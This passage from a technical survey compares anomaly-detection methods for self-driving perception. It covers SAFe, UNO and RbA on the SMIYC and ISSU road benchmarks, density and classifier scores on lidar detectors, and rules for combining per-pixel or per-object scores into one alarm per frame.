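*A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024), by Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, introduced UEM, which scores pixels with a likelihood ratio. ULRE, by Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, also estimates how uncertain the ratio is.

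A one-dimensional example shows how they depend on the proxies. Suppose known features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and proxies are Gaussian with mean 6 and variance 1. The score, which is the log ratio of proxy density to known density, is then $6z - 18$. An unknown object at $z = 6$ scores 18. One at $z = -6$ is equally improbable under the known density but scores −54, so it looks more familiar than a typical known vector. A plain density score would flag both. With more varied proxies, say with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, both objects score about 15.5.

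Delić and colleagues make the same objection to UEM, ULRE and FlowCLAS, that the quality and coverage of the proxy outliers limit what these methods can detect. However, the ratio need not flag odd-looking road that is improbable under both distributions.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC) is the usual benchmark for comparing these methods because its test labels are hidden and groups must submit their results to a public leaderboard. Its AnomalyTrack uses the RoadAnomaly21 dataset and its ObstacleTrack uses RoadObstacle21. On the ObstacleTrack, Chan and colleagues ignore pixels off the road, so known pixels make up only about 39% of an image.

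The table shows published results as of September 2026. Most rows come from the comparison by Delić and colleagues. The rows for PEBAL, DenseHybrid and Mask2Anomaly come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Outlier images in training | ObstacleTrack, AP / FPR95 | AnomalyTrack, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe (Delić and colleagues) | no | 95.5% / 0.04% | 95.9% / 4.1% |
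| PixOOD | no | 88.9% / 0.3% | 68.9% / 54.3% |
| VL4AD | no, text prompts | 78.7% / 0.6% | 92.9% / 3.3% |
| FlowCLAS | yes | 94.2% / 0.1% | 94.3% / 6.6% |
| UEM | yes | 94.4% / 0.1% | 95.6% / 4.7% |
| ULRE | yes | 91.1% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 5.8% |
| PEBAL | yes | 5.0% / 12.7% | 49.1% / 40.8% |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 87.1% / 0.2% | 78.0% / 9.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.3% / 0.2% | 88.7% / 14.6% |
| EAM | yes | 92.9% / 0.5% | 93.8% / 4.1% |
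| RbA | yes | 95.1% / 0.1% | 94.5% / 4.6% |
| UNO | yes | 93.2% / 0.2% | 96.3% / 2.0% |

Delić and colleagues don't say which variant of UNO they compare against, but the figures most likely belong to the one trained on outliers. Delić also co-authored UNO, so the comparison at least uses a method that SAFe's lead author knows well.

SAFe narrowly leads on obstacles and UNO on anomalies. Among the best six methods on either track, AP differs by little more than two points. SAFe's lower FPR95 on the ObstacleTrack matters more in practice. That rate corresponds to about 320 wrongly flagged road pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 image, compared with about 810 for RbA. An average obstacle covers about 2,100 pixels.

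SAFe's result includes its SAM 3 steps, but UNO's does not. Delić and colleagues applied the same steps to both methods on smaller public datasets. On Lost and Found, the steps raised UNO's AP from 81.8% to 89.1%, with an FPR95 of 1.1%, compared with 81.3% and 11.0% for SAFe. On RoadAnomaly, they barely changed UNO's AP, which was 88.6% with the steps, below SAFe's 93.7%. Outlier training therefore still has a clear advantage for small objects on roads much like those in Cityscapes.

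### ISSU: Indian roads

Laskar and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, built a harder benchmark, ISSU, from Indian driving data. It has its own training images, so researchers can compare training on Indian roads with training on Cityscapes. The static test set has 980 images, 132 of them taken in low light. The temporal test set has 1,138 images, 270 of them taken in low light, from 103 video clips filmed with a different camera.

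Annotators marked an object as an anomaly only if it lay within two metres of the road and was likely to damage a vehicle or change its path. The obstacle evaluation covers only the road and the anomalies, while the anomaly evaluation covers the whole image.

The table shows AP and FPR95 after training on Cityscapes. The SAFe results come from Delić and colleagues, and the rest from Laskar and colleagues. The PEBAL entry is a version adapted to Mask2Former. Laskar's co-authors include developers of PixOOD, EAM and UNO, so people behind both kinds of method contributed to the benchmark.

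| Method | Outliers | Obstacles, temporal | Obstacles, static | Anomalies, temporal | Anomalies, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | no | 85.8% / 4.8% | 93.8% / 1.7% | 28.7% / 20.4% | 32.1% / 16.9% |
| PixOOD | no | 84.3% / 10.8% | 92.3% / 5.1% | 4.8% / 80.7% | 11.4% / 73.7% |
| RbA | no | 32.5% / 99.3% | 62.4% / 99.1% | 15.7% / 98.5% | 43.3% / 97.3% |
| RbA | yes | 37.9% / 87.9% | 76.1% / 68.9% | 24.6% / 91.6% | 56.4% / 80.7% |
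| PEBAL | yes | 29.4% / 67.1% | 73.6% / 40.8% | 16.1% / 79.5% | 48.3% / 64.9% |
| EAM | yes | 43.0% / 98.3% | 61.4% / 93.4% | 35.6% / 96.4% | 54.5% / 95.4% |
| UNO | yes | 49.1% / 90.5% | 66.3% / 90.8% | 37.2% / 92.4% | 55.5% / 92.9% |

SAFe's AP is 37 points higher than UNO's on temporal obstacles. On static anomalies its AP is 23 points lower, but its FPR95 is much better, at 16.9% against UNO's 92.9%. Training on outlier images improves RbA on every reported measure, but RbA still performs poorly. The same training lowers the adapted PEBAL's AP on temporal obstacles, which is 34.2% without outliers.

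### Why the order changes

Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from the change of country. When trained on Indian images, SAFe and RbA both reach an AP of 95.8% on static obstacles. When trained on Cityscapes instead, SAFe falls to 93.8% and RbA to 76.1%. Laskar and colleagues note that road surfaces look alike across countries and that pixel-scoring methods are more robust in this setting.

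The rest of an Indian street looks much less like a German one, and a density score responds to unfamiliar buildings and vehicles as well as unfamiliar obstacles. On static anomalies, changing the training data lowered SAFe's AP from 58.8% to 32.1%. RbA's AP also fell, from 79.1% to 56.4%, and its FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 80.7%, while SAFe's barely changed. A new camera alone can reverse the ranking. With Indian training images, SAFe trails RbA on the static anomalies but leads on the temporal ones, 54.2% to 37.7%.

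Object size also matters. An average object covers 4.1% of the image in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.10% in RoadObstacle21. Laskar and colleagues sorted ISSU's anomalies by size and computed the F1 score for each group. On the static images, PixOOD reached 22.4% for tiny objects and 20.3% for very large ones, while RbA with outliers reached 11.9% for tiny objects and 69.9% for very large ones. A method that scores patches separately may find parts of a large object that resemble parts of known classes, whereas a mask method can treat the object as a whole. UNO did better than PixOOD in every size group, so a foundation model with coarse patches does not necessarily have an advantage on small objects.

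The ranking of methods can also reverse with the metric, most sharply under FPR95. RbA and UNO catch about 80% of the anomalous pixels while flagging at most 15% of the ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold further adds only false alarms until it nearly reaches the bottom of its range, because the remaining objects lie in regions the network confidently labelled as a known class, like the sofa labelled "car". If a car can tolerate missing a fifth of the anomalous pixels, UNO is the better choice on static anomalies, catching 79% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 33% for PixOOD. If the car has to catch 95%, SAFe still flags 17% of all ordinary pixels, which is far too many for an alarm over the whole image. On the road surface, SAFe flags 1.7% to 4.8% of ordinary pixels at that detection rate, which is much closer to practical.

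The ranking also changes when methods are scored on whole objects. On static obstacles with Cityscapes training, PixOOD's AP is 26 points higher than UNO's, but its F1 score over whole objects is 28.0%, against 38.5% for UNO. On SMIYC, ContMAV, from *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), ranked first on three of the five metrics, fourth on AP and sixth on sIoU, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true objects.

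*OoDIS* (2024) adds outlines for individual objects to SMIYC and Lost and Found, so a method must also separate obstacles that touch. SAFe reaches an object-level AP of 41.7% on the road obstacles, compared with 27.2% for UGainS, the best earlier method in the same table. Both are far below the pixel scores above, though the two kinds of AP aren't directly comparable.

Small validation sets make narrow leads less trustworthy. SMIYC provides only 10 validation images for anomalies and 30 for obstacles, so one badly scored object can change the anomaly AP considerably. Delić and colleagues tuned SAFe on three sets with only 190 images in total, and they also used validation images to compute the statistics that put its densities on a common scale. Competing methods also have settings that favour them. Mask2Anomaly suppresses scores on all background classes except road, which suits driving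 but works poorly elsewhere. In a test by Galesso and colleagues with 150 known indoor and outdoor classes, its AP was 18.2%, against 63.0% for their diffusion method.

The backbones also differ. In ISSU, Laskar and colleagues ran EAM and UNO on a large transformer (Swin-L), RbA on a smaller one, Mask2Anomaly on a frozen ResNet-50 and PixOOD on DINOv2. They followed each paper's recommended configuration, which is fair to the published methods but doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the backbone.

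### Vision-language rivals

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so an engineer can describe known classes or unknown objects in words. VL4AD compares image features with the vectors of text prompts. It does well on SMIYC's larger anomalies and poorly on obstacles (see table). Delić and colleagues object that it depends on a hand-written list of concepts.

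Yan and Elger (2026) add CLIP to an unmodified Mask2Former, without retraining or outlier images. One of the 100 queries always outlines the road. Their method fills in the outline, treats any gap inside it as a possible obstacle, and passes the cropped image to CLIP with 19 prompts such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". The gap gets an anomaly score of 0.99 if no known class scores above 0.8, and 0.05 otherwise.

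On the Lost and Found validation images, the method reaches an AP of 67.4%, or 75.0% with extra prompts for unusual objects. Its FPR95 is 11.2%. The 75.0% is the highest AP in their comparison, but their table omits EAM, which has an AP of 81.5% and an FPR95 of 4.2% in the results that Galesso and colleagues collected for the same images. The method relies on knowing that the twentieth query corresponds to the road, and on four other queries that earlier researchers found to respond to anomalies. A newly trained Mask2Former would probably assign its queries differently, so an engineer would have to identify them again.

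He and colleagues (2026) keep outlier exposure and use language mainly to reduce false alarms on sky and vegetation. They start from Mask2Anomaly and train an extra module that aligns the features of each pixel and each mask with CLIP's vectors for the known classes. For each class, the method combines the segmenter's confidence, the similarity between the pixel and the class text, and the similarity between the whole image and the class text, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The anomaly score is one minus the highest combined value.

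Suppose a strange cloud and a sofa both get a confidence of 0.5 and a whole-image similarity of 0.5, but the cloud's pixels have a similarity of 0.9 with "sky" and the sofa's have at most 0.2 with any class. The cloud scores 0.42 and the sofa 0.56, whereas confidence alone would have given them the same score.

On the Lost and Found validation images, this raised Mask2Anomaly's AP from 46.0% to 69.5%, but also raised its FPR95 from 4.4% to 8.4%. Speed fell from 8.3 to 6.7 images per second on a consumer graphics card, which is still about 50 times as fast as SAFe, though the image sizes may differ.

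The SMIYC results from He and colleagues need more caution. They report an AP of 95.1% on anomalies, but they had labels only for the 10 validation images. The 88.7% they give for Mask2Anomaly equals the figure Galesso and colleagues list for the hidden test set, which suggests that the 95.1% and 88.7% describe different images. He and colleagues also set the three weights by hand on several datasets, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

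## Do density scores work on lidar 3D detectors?

Density scores have worked in one lidar test and failed in another. On KITTI scenes with unfamiliar objects inserted into them, a normalizing flow matched softmax confidence. On nuScenes, where the unfamiliar objects were real ones from rare classes, a similar flow's AUROC was 22 points lower than that of softmax confidence. The best-supported explanation is that the flow's training was unstable.

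### From a point cloud to one vector per object

A lidar sweep is a list of points, each with a 3D position and an intensity (the strength of the returned pulse). PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, sorts the points into vertical columns called pillars, and a small network turns the points in each pillar into one vector. These vectors form a grid over the ground called the bird's-eye-view map. Convolutional layers process this map like an image, and the head predicts class scores and 3D boxes from the result. Other detectors also divide the space by height, into voxels, and flatten the voxels into a map later.

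The cells have a fixed size in metres, so a car covers about as many of them at 60 metres as at 10, whereas in a camera image it shrinks with distance. This makes an object's vector easy to find. PointPillars places template boxes, called anchors, at every cell and adjusts them to fit the objects. Huang and colleagues take the vector at the cell whose anchor produced the final box. CenterPoint has no anchors and instead predicts a heatmap for each class, with peaks at the objects' centres. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) take the 512 numbers at the centre of the predicted box, interpolated between neighbouring cells.

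An object returns fewer lidar points as it gets farther away, although its size on the map stays the same. If a lidar sends out a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 420 points at 10 metres and about 26 at 40 metres. A parked car that hides the pedestrian's legs reduces the count further. The network must compute the pedestrian's feature vector from the points that remain.

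This variation can cause errors when each class is modeled with one Gaussian. Suppose one feature averages 0 for near cars and 6 for distant ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and half the cars are distant. A single Gaussian fitted to all the cars has a mean of 3 and a variance of 10. An unknown object with a value of 3 then has a distance of zero, although it is three standard deviations from each group's mean. A flow or a mixture can model the groups separately. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kösel and colleagues report results by distance, so it is unclear how much this matters in real detectors.

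### Inserted objects on KITTI

Huang and colleagues trained PointPillars to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI, which has few labels for anything else. To get unknown objects, they inserted the points of single objects into recorded sweeps. They kept each object at its original distance from the sensor so that its number of points stayed plausible, placed it in a random direction around the car, and adjusted its intensities to match KITTI's. They left the points behind it, where a real object would cast a lidar shadow, because the detector's training already included pasted objects.

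The objects came from four sources: the CARLA driving simulator, objects that KITTI's usual evaluation ignores, street furniture in KITTI that the detector mistakes for pedestrians (such as potted plants, bike racks and signs), and unusual vehicles from the Waymo Open Dataset, such as excavators and scooters. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three repetitions of the whole experiment.

| Score | All | CARLA | KITTI, ignored | KITTI, false pedestrians | Waymo vehicles |
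|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.8% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 88.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 90.3% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 85.4% |

The flow beats softmax confidence by 0.3 points overall, which is less than the standard deviation of the flow's results. Its FPR95 is better, at 26.7% compared with 33.8% for softmax and 51.0% for the Mahalanobis distance, but Huang and colleagues don't specify which group counts as positive.

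Each score also does poorly on some kinds of objects. The flow leads softmax by 9 points on the false pedestrians, which include a bike rack detected with 0.86 confidence. Softmax leads by 10 points on the ignored KITTI objects, and the Mahalanobis distance is best on the Waymo vehicles. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many objects come from each source, and nobody knows the right mix for real roads. Huang and colleagues suggest combining several scores.

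They also compared features from different layers and found that the Mahalanobis distance worked far better on the final backbone features than on the raw class scores. Kösel and colleagues also found that late features worked better when they trained a classifier on CenterPoint's layers. The classifier reached an AUROC of 89.0% with the final map before the head and 84.9% with the early 3D layers. Those early layers have the residual connections and batch normalization that Wilson and colleagues had recommended for camera detectors, so the advice did not carry over to lidar.

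Huang and colleagues chose the layer for each feature-based score based on how well that layer did on the test unknowns, so the figures for the flow and the Mahalanobis distance are somewhat optimistic.

### Rare classes on nuScenes

Kösel and colleagues argue that inserted objects carry artificial clues, such as odd intensities and missing shadows, that a detector could pick up. They instead use real objects that the nuScenes lidar recorded in the scene. Their unknowns are the nine rarer classes that the dataset's official ten-class detection task leaves out, including animals, debris, strollers and "pushable-pullable" objects such as wheelbarrows.

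Before training, they removed every scene that contained one of the nine, about 35% of the training data, so the detector wouldn't learn to treat these objects as background. The detector lost little accuracy, with an mAP of 54.1% against 55.6% for the official version. At test time, a prediction counts if its centre lies within half a metre of an annotated object's centre on the map. Unknown objects without a box don't affect the results, as in the usual camera benchmarks.

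Their own method trains a small classifier on artificial unknowns, made by rescaling known objects. Each dimension has an 80% chance of shrinking to between 0.1 and 0.5 times its original size, and otherwise grows to between 1.5 and 3 times. A car 4.5 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.6 high might become an object 1.35 metres long, 0.76 wide and 3.2 high. The classifier's inputs are the object's feature vector, box and class scores.

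*ALOOD* repeats the test on the voxel and pillar versions of CenterPoint. It also adds a method that maps each object's vector close to CLIP's text features for a sentence such as "This object is a car". An object that matches none of the ten class sentences gets a high novelty score.

The table gives AUROC, FPR95 with known objects as the positives, and AP with unknown objects as the positives.

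| Score | Voxels | Pillars |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.9% / 44.6% / 13.7% | 90.4% / 46.0% / 19.3% |
| Energy | 82.2% / 73.8% / 5.3% | 78.8% / 89.2% / 5.7% |
| Normalizing flow | 67.0% / 85.9% / 3.0% | not tested |
| Classifier on rescaled objects | 89.0% / 37.0% / 24.7% | 84.2% / 66.7% / 10.2% |
| ALOOD | 90.2% / 37.3% / 21.5% | 91.2% / 38.8% / 24.7% |

About 2% of the annotated objects are unknown, so the flow's AP of 3.0% is close to that of a random score. Kösel and colleagues did not test a Mahalanobis distance.

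About three quarters of the benchmark's unknown objects are pushable-pullable, so its figures mostly measure how well a score finds one kind of small object. This favors the rescaling classifier, whose artificial unknowns are mostly small too. The benchmark also counts ambulances and police vehicles as unknown, although "car" or "truck" would often be a usable label for them.

### Why did the flow do so much worse?

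If artificial clues had helped the flow on KITTI, it should have done best on objects from other sensors, whose intensities are hardest to match, but it did not do so consistently. Its AUROC was 93.6% on the simulated objects and 85.4% on the Waymo objects, compared with 91.7% and 85.8% on the two sets of KITTI's own objects. The missing shadows are harder to rule out as a clue, because objects from all four sources lacked them.

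In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reject both protocols because inserted objects look artificial and reserving rare classes limits the variety of both known and unknown objects. Their detector, which combines a camera with lidar, labels an object harmful if it lies in a zone ahead of the car, whether its class is known or unknown. The zone's length is a fixed minimum plus two metres for every metre per second of speed, so at 50 km/h it extends about 28 metres beyond the minimum. They trained and tested the detector in the CARLA simulator and have not yet tested it on real lidar data.

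The number of known classes also rose from three on KITTI to ten on nuScenes, where cars outnumber bicycles by 34 to 1 in the validation data. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of lidar scores in general to class imbalance, and correct each score with a learned model of how the network's outputs are distributed. For a flow on 512 numbers, however, rarity alone should have little effect, as with the class prior in the earlier trailer example. The imbalance would matter more if the flow had too few bicycles to learn how their features are distributed.

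The detectors also differed, and a score trained on one detector's features may not suit another's. On nuScenes, switching CenterPoint from voxels to pillars raised the FPR95 of the rescaling classifier from 37.0% to 66.7%, while that of softmax confidence barely changed. Nobody has rerun the flow on the pillar version, which is closer to PointPillars.

Huang and colleagues kept only inserted objects with a confidence above 0.3, which would favour the flow on KITTI. Suppose 60 of 100 unknown objects have a confidence below 0.3 and all known objects have one above it. Softmax confidence separates those 60 perfectly from the known objects. If its AUROC on the other 40 is 80%, its AUROC on all 100 is 92%, so the filter lowers it by 12 points. The filter would not lower the AUROC of a density score unrelated to confidence. But this can explain only why softmax did relatively badly on KITTI. Softmax's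 AUROC was almost the same in both studies, while the flow's fell by 23 points.

The spread between training runs is the strongest clue to why the flow did poorly. Kösel and colleagues trained it five times with different random seeds, and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 13.4 points, compared with 0.1 for the classifier. The flow's average is still reliably below softmax, because the standard error over five runs is about 6 points. But a run only 1.6 standard deviations above the average would have matched softmax, so a large part of the failure comes from how the flow was fitted.

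The classifier still reached an AUROC of 88.6% when it received only the feature vector, without the box and the class scores, so the vectors themselves contained enough information to detect unknown objects. The classifier had learned from artificial unknowns which differences matter, whereas a flow learns only from known objects which vectors are improbable. A stable flow might therefore do better than 67.0% and still trail the classifier.

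### Boxes where there is no object

A flow of the same size did much better on a third lidar detector, PV-RCNN++, although in a different task. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, wanted to catch false detections, such as a pedestrian reported in a roadside bush. They count a box as an outlier if it overlaps the annotated box by less than 0.7 for vehicles or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so badly placed boxes on real objects count too. For example, a box shifted by 0.8 metres along a 4.5-metre car has an overlap of 3.7/5.3, or 0.698, which is below the vehicle threshold.

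The flow had an AUROC of 92.2% on KITTI and 92.3% on Waymo, while the Mahalanobis distance reached no more than about 86% on either. But the detector's own confidence did as well as the flow or better, at 94.0% and 92.5%. Piroli and colleagues plotted the features and found many false detections close to the known objects, the same problem as with the zebra that was mistaken for a horse.

LS-VOS adapts the virtual outliers of VOS. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it, learns the features of known objects. Adding random noise to the compressed vector before reconstruction produces an outlier, and more noise puts it farther from the known objects. The autoencoder replaces the Gaussian of VOS, so the method doesn't assume that each class's features are normally distributed. A small extra head then learns to separate known objects from the virtual outliers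 and from real false detections in the training data.

| Training on KITTI | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, detector's own confidence | 94.0% | 32.3% |
| Random noise as outliers | 94.8% | 29.0% |
| VOS | 95.1% | 28.4% |
| LS-VOS | 95.5% | 26.5% |

As with VOS on camera images, pure noise worked nearly as well as the carefully sampled outliers. The real false detections may account for part of the gain in LS-VOS. LS-VOS training also raised the detector's calibration error from 0.28 to 0.35, and detectors trained with artificial outliers tended to report more objects per sweep.

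### Scores for every lidar point

A lidar segmenter labels every point, so its scores, like pixel scores, don't require bounding boxes. Many earlier methods train on artificial unknowns. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) traces this practice to REAL, a segmenter with extra outputs that learn from rescaled objects. Kösel and colleagues later used the same idea for detectors.

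*Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) uses Gaussian mixtures and needs no examples of unknown objects. It arranges each sweep as an image of 64 × 1,024 pixels, where each pixel holds the position, intensity and distance of one point. A segmenter computes 32 features per pixel, and training fits two Gaussians to each class, as in GMMSeg. The method then treats the means and variances of these Gaussians as uncertain and draws 20 slightly different mixtures. Each mixture predicts a class, and the entropy of the 20 predictions is the anomaly score. If 18 mixtures predict "car" and two predict "truck", the entropy is 0.33, and if all 20 agree, it is zero.

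This score measures disagreement, not density, but it can still respond to unfamiliar vectors. In the two-dimensional example with cars and pedestrians, the point (0, 15) has a squared distance of 900 from the car mean and 916 from the pedestrian mean. If one sampled mixture gives cars a 2% smaller variance in the second coordinate, the distance from the car mean rises to 918 and the vote switches to "pedestrian". At (0, 1.5), the distances are 9 and 25, and the same change does not affect the vote. The effect of small variance errors grows with distance, so the mixtures disagree more often about remote vectors.

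The test used SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. The unknowns were objects outside its 19 classes, such as trash bins, placards and animals, and they were the positives for FPR95.

| Score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.4% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| Ensemble of segmenters | 73.0% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| GMMSeg | 87.6% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| 20 sampled mixtures | 91.1% | 37.7% | 40.1% |

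Training the segmenter with a mixture produced most of the gain in AUROC, and the sampling added 3.4 points. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner scored GMMSeg by the entropy of its class probabilities, not by the density that Liang and colleagues had used on camera images, so the experiment doesn't show whether sampling beats a plain density score. The remaining false alarms were often on cyclists and on thin structures such as poles and fences.

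Real lidar data with labelled road hazards is scarce. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) described lidar research as limited and without a dedicated benchmark. STU, published the same year, contains real hazards but only in clear daytime conditions. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) also covers night, cloud, rain and snow. It has 12,661 sweeps from a 128-beam lidar, and its unknown objects include boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping carts on or beside the road. The training scenes contain only known classes.

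The table gives results on the test scenes, with unknown points as the positives. The names in the first column are lidar segmenters, and RbA is the "rejected by all" score from the camera benchmarks.

| Segmenter and score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former, softmax | 26.4% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.8% | 3.5% | 45.9% |
| LCPS, softmax | 78.8% | 1.1% | 47.3% |
| LCPS, RbA | 50.7% | 0.4% | 96.2% |
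| Mask4Former3D, softmax | 79.4% | 10.3% | 98.7% |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.9% | 12.6% | 100% |
| LIDO, feature-based score | 91.7% | 4.4% | 32.7% |

In DriveOSS, the performance of scores computed from a network's outputs varies widely with the network, and P3Former's softmax score does far worse than chance. LIDO, which scores points from their features, has the best AUROC and FPR95. This favours feature-based scoring, but none of the methods fits a Gaussian or a flow to the features, so the results don't show whether a density score would work on real hazards in bad weather.

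Even LIDO is far from usable as an alarm. Yan and colleagues set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points on validation scenes, then measured the IoU of the "unknown" label on the test scenes. LIDO scored highest, at 1.07%. Unknown points are so rare that false alarms far outnumber correct detections. A test sweep has about 308 unknown points on average. If it also has 100,000 known points, a false-positive rate of 32.7% flags about 32,700 of them along with 293 unknown points, which gives an IoU of 0.9%. The same threshold cut LIDO's mean IoU on the known classes from 41.0% to 23.0%, because so many correctly labelled points became "unknown".

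## How do many object and pixel scores become one alarm for a frame?

An engineer can reduce a frame's scores to one number, such as their maximum or mean, and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. The maximum picks out a small obstacle but can miss fog, and the mean does the opposite. An engineer can also skip the local scores and fit one density to whole-image feature vectors. This density separates night and heavy fog well from clear days, but published tests give much weaker evidence that it responds to a single object on the road.

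### Five rules on one invented street

Suppose a score map has 10,000 cells. In an ordinary frame, a parked car covers 200 cells. The 20 cells along its outline score 6 because they mix two classes, and all other cells score 1. Now change the frame in four ways, one at a time:

- A distant sofa covers 10 road cells, and each scores 9.
- Fog raises every cell that scored 1 to a score of 3.
- Glare raises a single road cell to 12.
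- Ten cars are parked on the street instead of one.

The table shows five rules applied to each version. The top 1% are the 100 highest-scoring cells. The segment-wise maximum averages the scores inside each segment, such as the car or the road, and takes the highest average.

| Rule | Ordinary | Sofa | Fog | Glare | Ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Mean | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
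| Mean of the top 1% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Share of cells above 5 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 2.00% |
| Segment-wise maximum | 1.5 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The maximum is the same for the fog as for the ordinary frame. It is higher for the sofa, but highest for the glare. The mean triples in fog but barely changes for the sofa, and it is higher for the street with ten cars than for the one with the sofa. The share of cells above 5 also fails to detect the fog. With the threshold lowered to 2, the share is 100% in fog, but the sofa still adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

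Most published comparisons of these rules come from factory inspection, where camera images are used to find defects in manufactured parts. According to *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025), the maximum is popular because it tends to give good results, although it doesn't reflect the size or number of the anomalous areas. *MSFlow* (2023), which scores images with normalizing flows, averages only the highest scores, because the many low scores from defect-free regions would keep the overall mean low even when there is a small defect.

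For a map of $H \times W$ scores, the top-$k$ mean is

$$S = \frac1k\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i, \qquad k = \max\big(1, \lfloor HWr \rfloor\big),$$

where $r$ is the chosen share of the map. *StructCore* (2026) uses $r = 0.01$. It keeps the maximum as the base score and adds a term for how the high scores spread over the map, compared with maps from normal training images.

*GeneralAD* (2024) notes that the best $k$ depends on the size of the anomaly. *UniFormaly* (2023) uses a top-$k$ share to cover anomalies from a local defect to a whole image. A carmaker can't assume one size, because the same obstacle covers four times as many pixels at half the distance. An average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 fills only a tenth of the top 1% of cells, and the highest-scoring ordinary cells fill the rest. In the invented street, averaging the top 0.1% gives 9.0 for the sofa, 6.6 for the glare and 6.0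 for the other three frames, so it works much like a maximum but is less sensitive to one bad cell.

The segment-wise maximum does best here, but only if the segmenter outlines the sofa. If the sofa falls inside a road segment of 4,000 cells, that segment averages 1.02 and the frame's score stays at 1.5. (SAFe, by Delić and colleagues, averages pixel scores over segments and has the same weakness.)

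Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) call aggregation, the step that combines pixel scores into one score per image, crucial but neglected. Their study, *ValUES*, tested uncertainty scores for segmenters, including on a shift from the video game GTA5 to Cityscapes. They warn that the number of foreground pixels strongly affects a mean and that a sum can favour images with large objects. They also criticize an earlier study for comparing a score that needs no aggregation with scores that were simply averaged, because the averaging may have made those scores perform worse.

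### Why twenty objects produce so many false alarms

Suppose a detector's density score wrongly flags each known object with probability $p$, and the software raises an alarm for a frame if the score flags any box in it. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a frame with $n$ known objects is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and 20 objects, that is 64%.

To hold the frame at 5%, each object may raise a false alarm with probability

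$$p = 1 - 0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.26\%.$$

The stricter threshold misses more unknown objects. Suppose the scores of known objects follow a Gaussian, and an unknown object scores three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. A 5% threshold catches 91% of unknown objects, and a 0.26% threshold catches 58%. The stricter threshold is also harder to estimate. If an engineer sets it at the largest distance among held-out objects, it takes about 390 objects to reach an expected false-alarm rate of 0.26%. A separate threshold for trailers would need about 390 held-out trailers.

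Even a 5% false-alarm rate per frame is too high for driving, because at ten frames per second it means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one per hour would allow only one in 36,000 frames, or about 1.4 per million objects at 20 objects per frame. Software can reduce false alarms by requiring the same object to exceed the threshold in three consecutive frames. If errors were independent between frames, this would cut a 5% rate to about 0.01%. But a hedge that looks odd in one frame usually looks odd in the next, so the real reduction is much smaller.

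A pixel false-positive rate of 0.1% on an image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels flags about 2,100 pixels, roughly as many as an average obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers. At a stride of 16, the same rate flags about eight of the 8,192 cells. If false positives were independent across cells, 99.97% of ordinary frames would have at least one flagged cell.

### Correcting for object count and correlated scores

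Frames differ in how many objects they contain, so one fixed threshold gives crowded streets more false alarms than empty roads. An engineer can correct for this by converting each object's distance into the share $p$ of known objects that are at least as atypical. If $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share in a frame with $n$ objects, the corrected value is

$$p_{\text{frame}} = 1-(1-p_{\min})^n,$$

and the software raises an alarm when it falls below 5%. For the giraffe that Lee, Park and Kang tested, the share was about 2 in 1,000. In a frame with three objects, the corrected value is 0.6%, which triggers the alarm. With 40 objects it is 7.7%, which doesn't. The correction keeps false alarms steady but makes the monitor less sensitive on a busy street, where a missed object may matter most.

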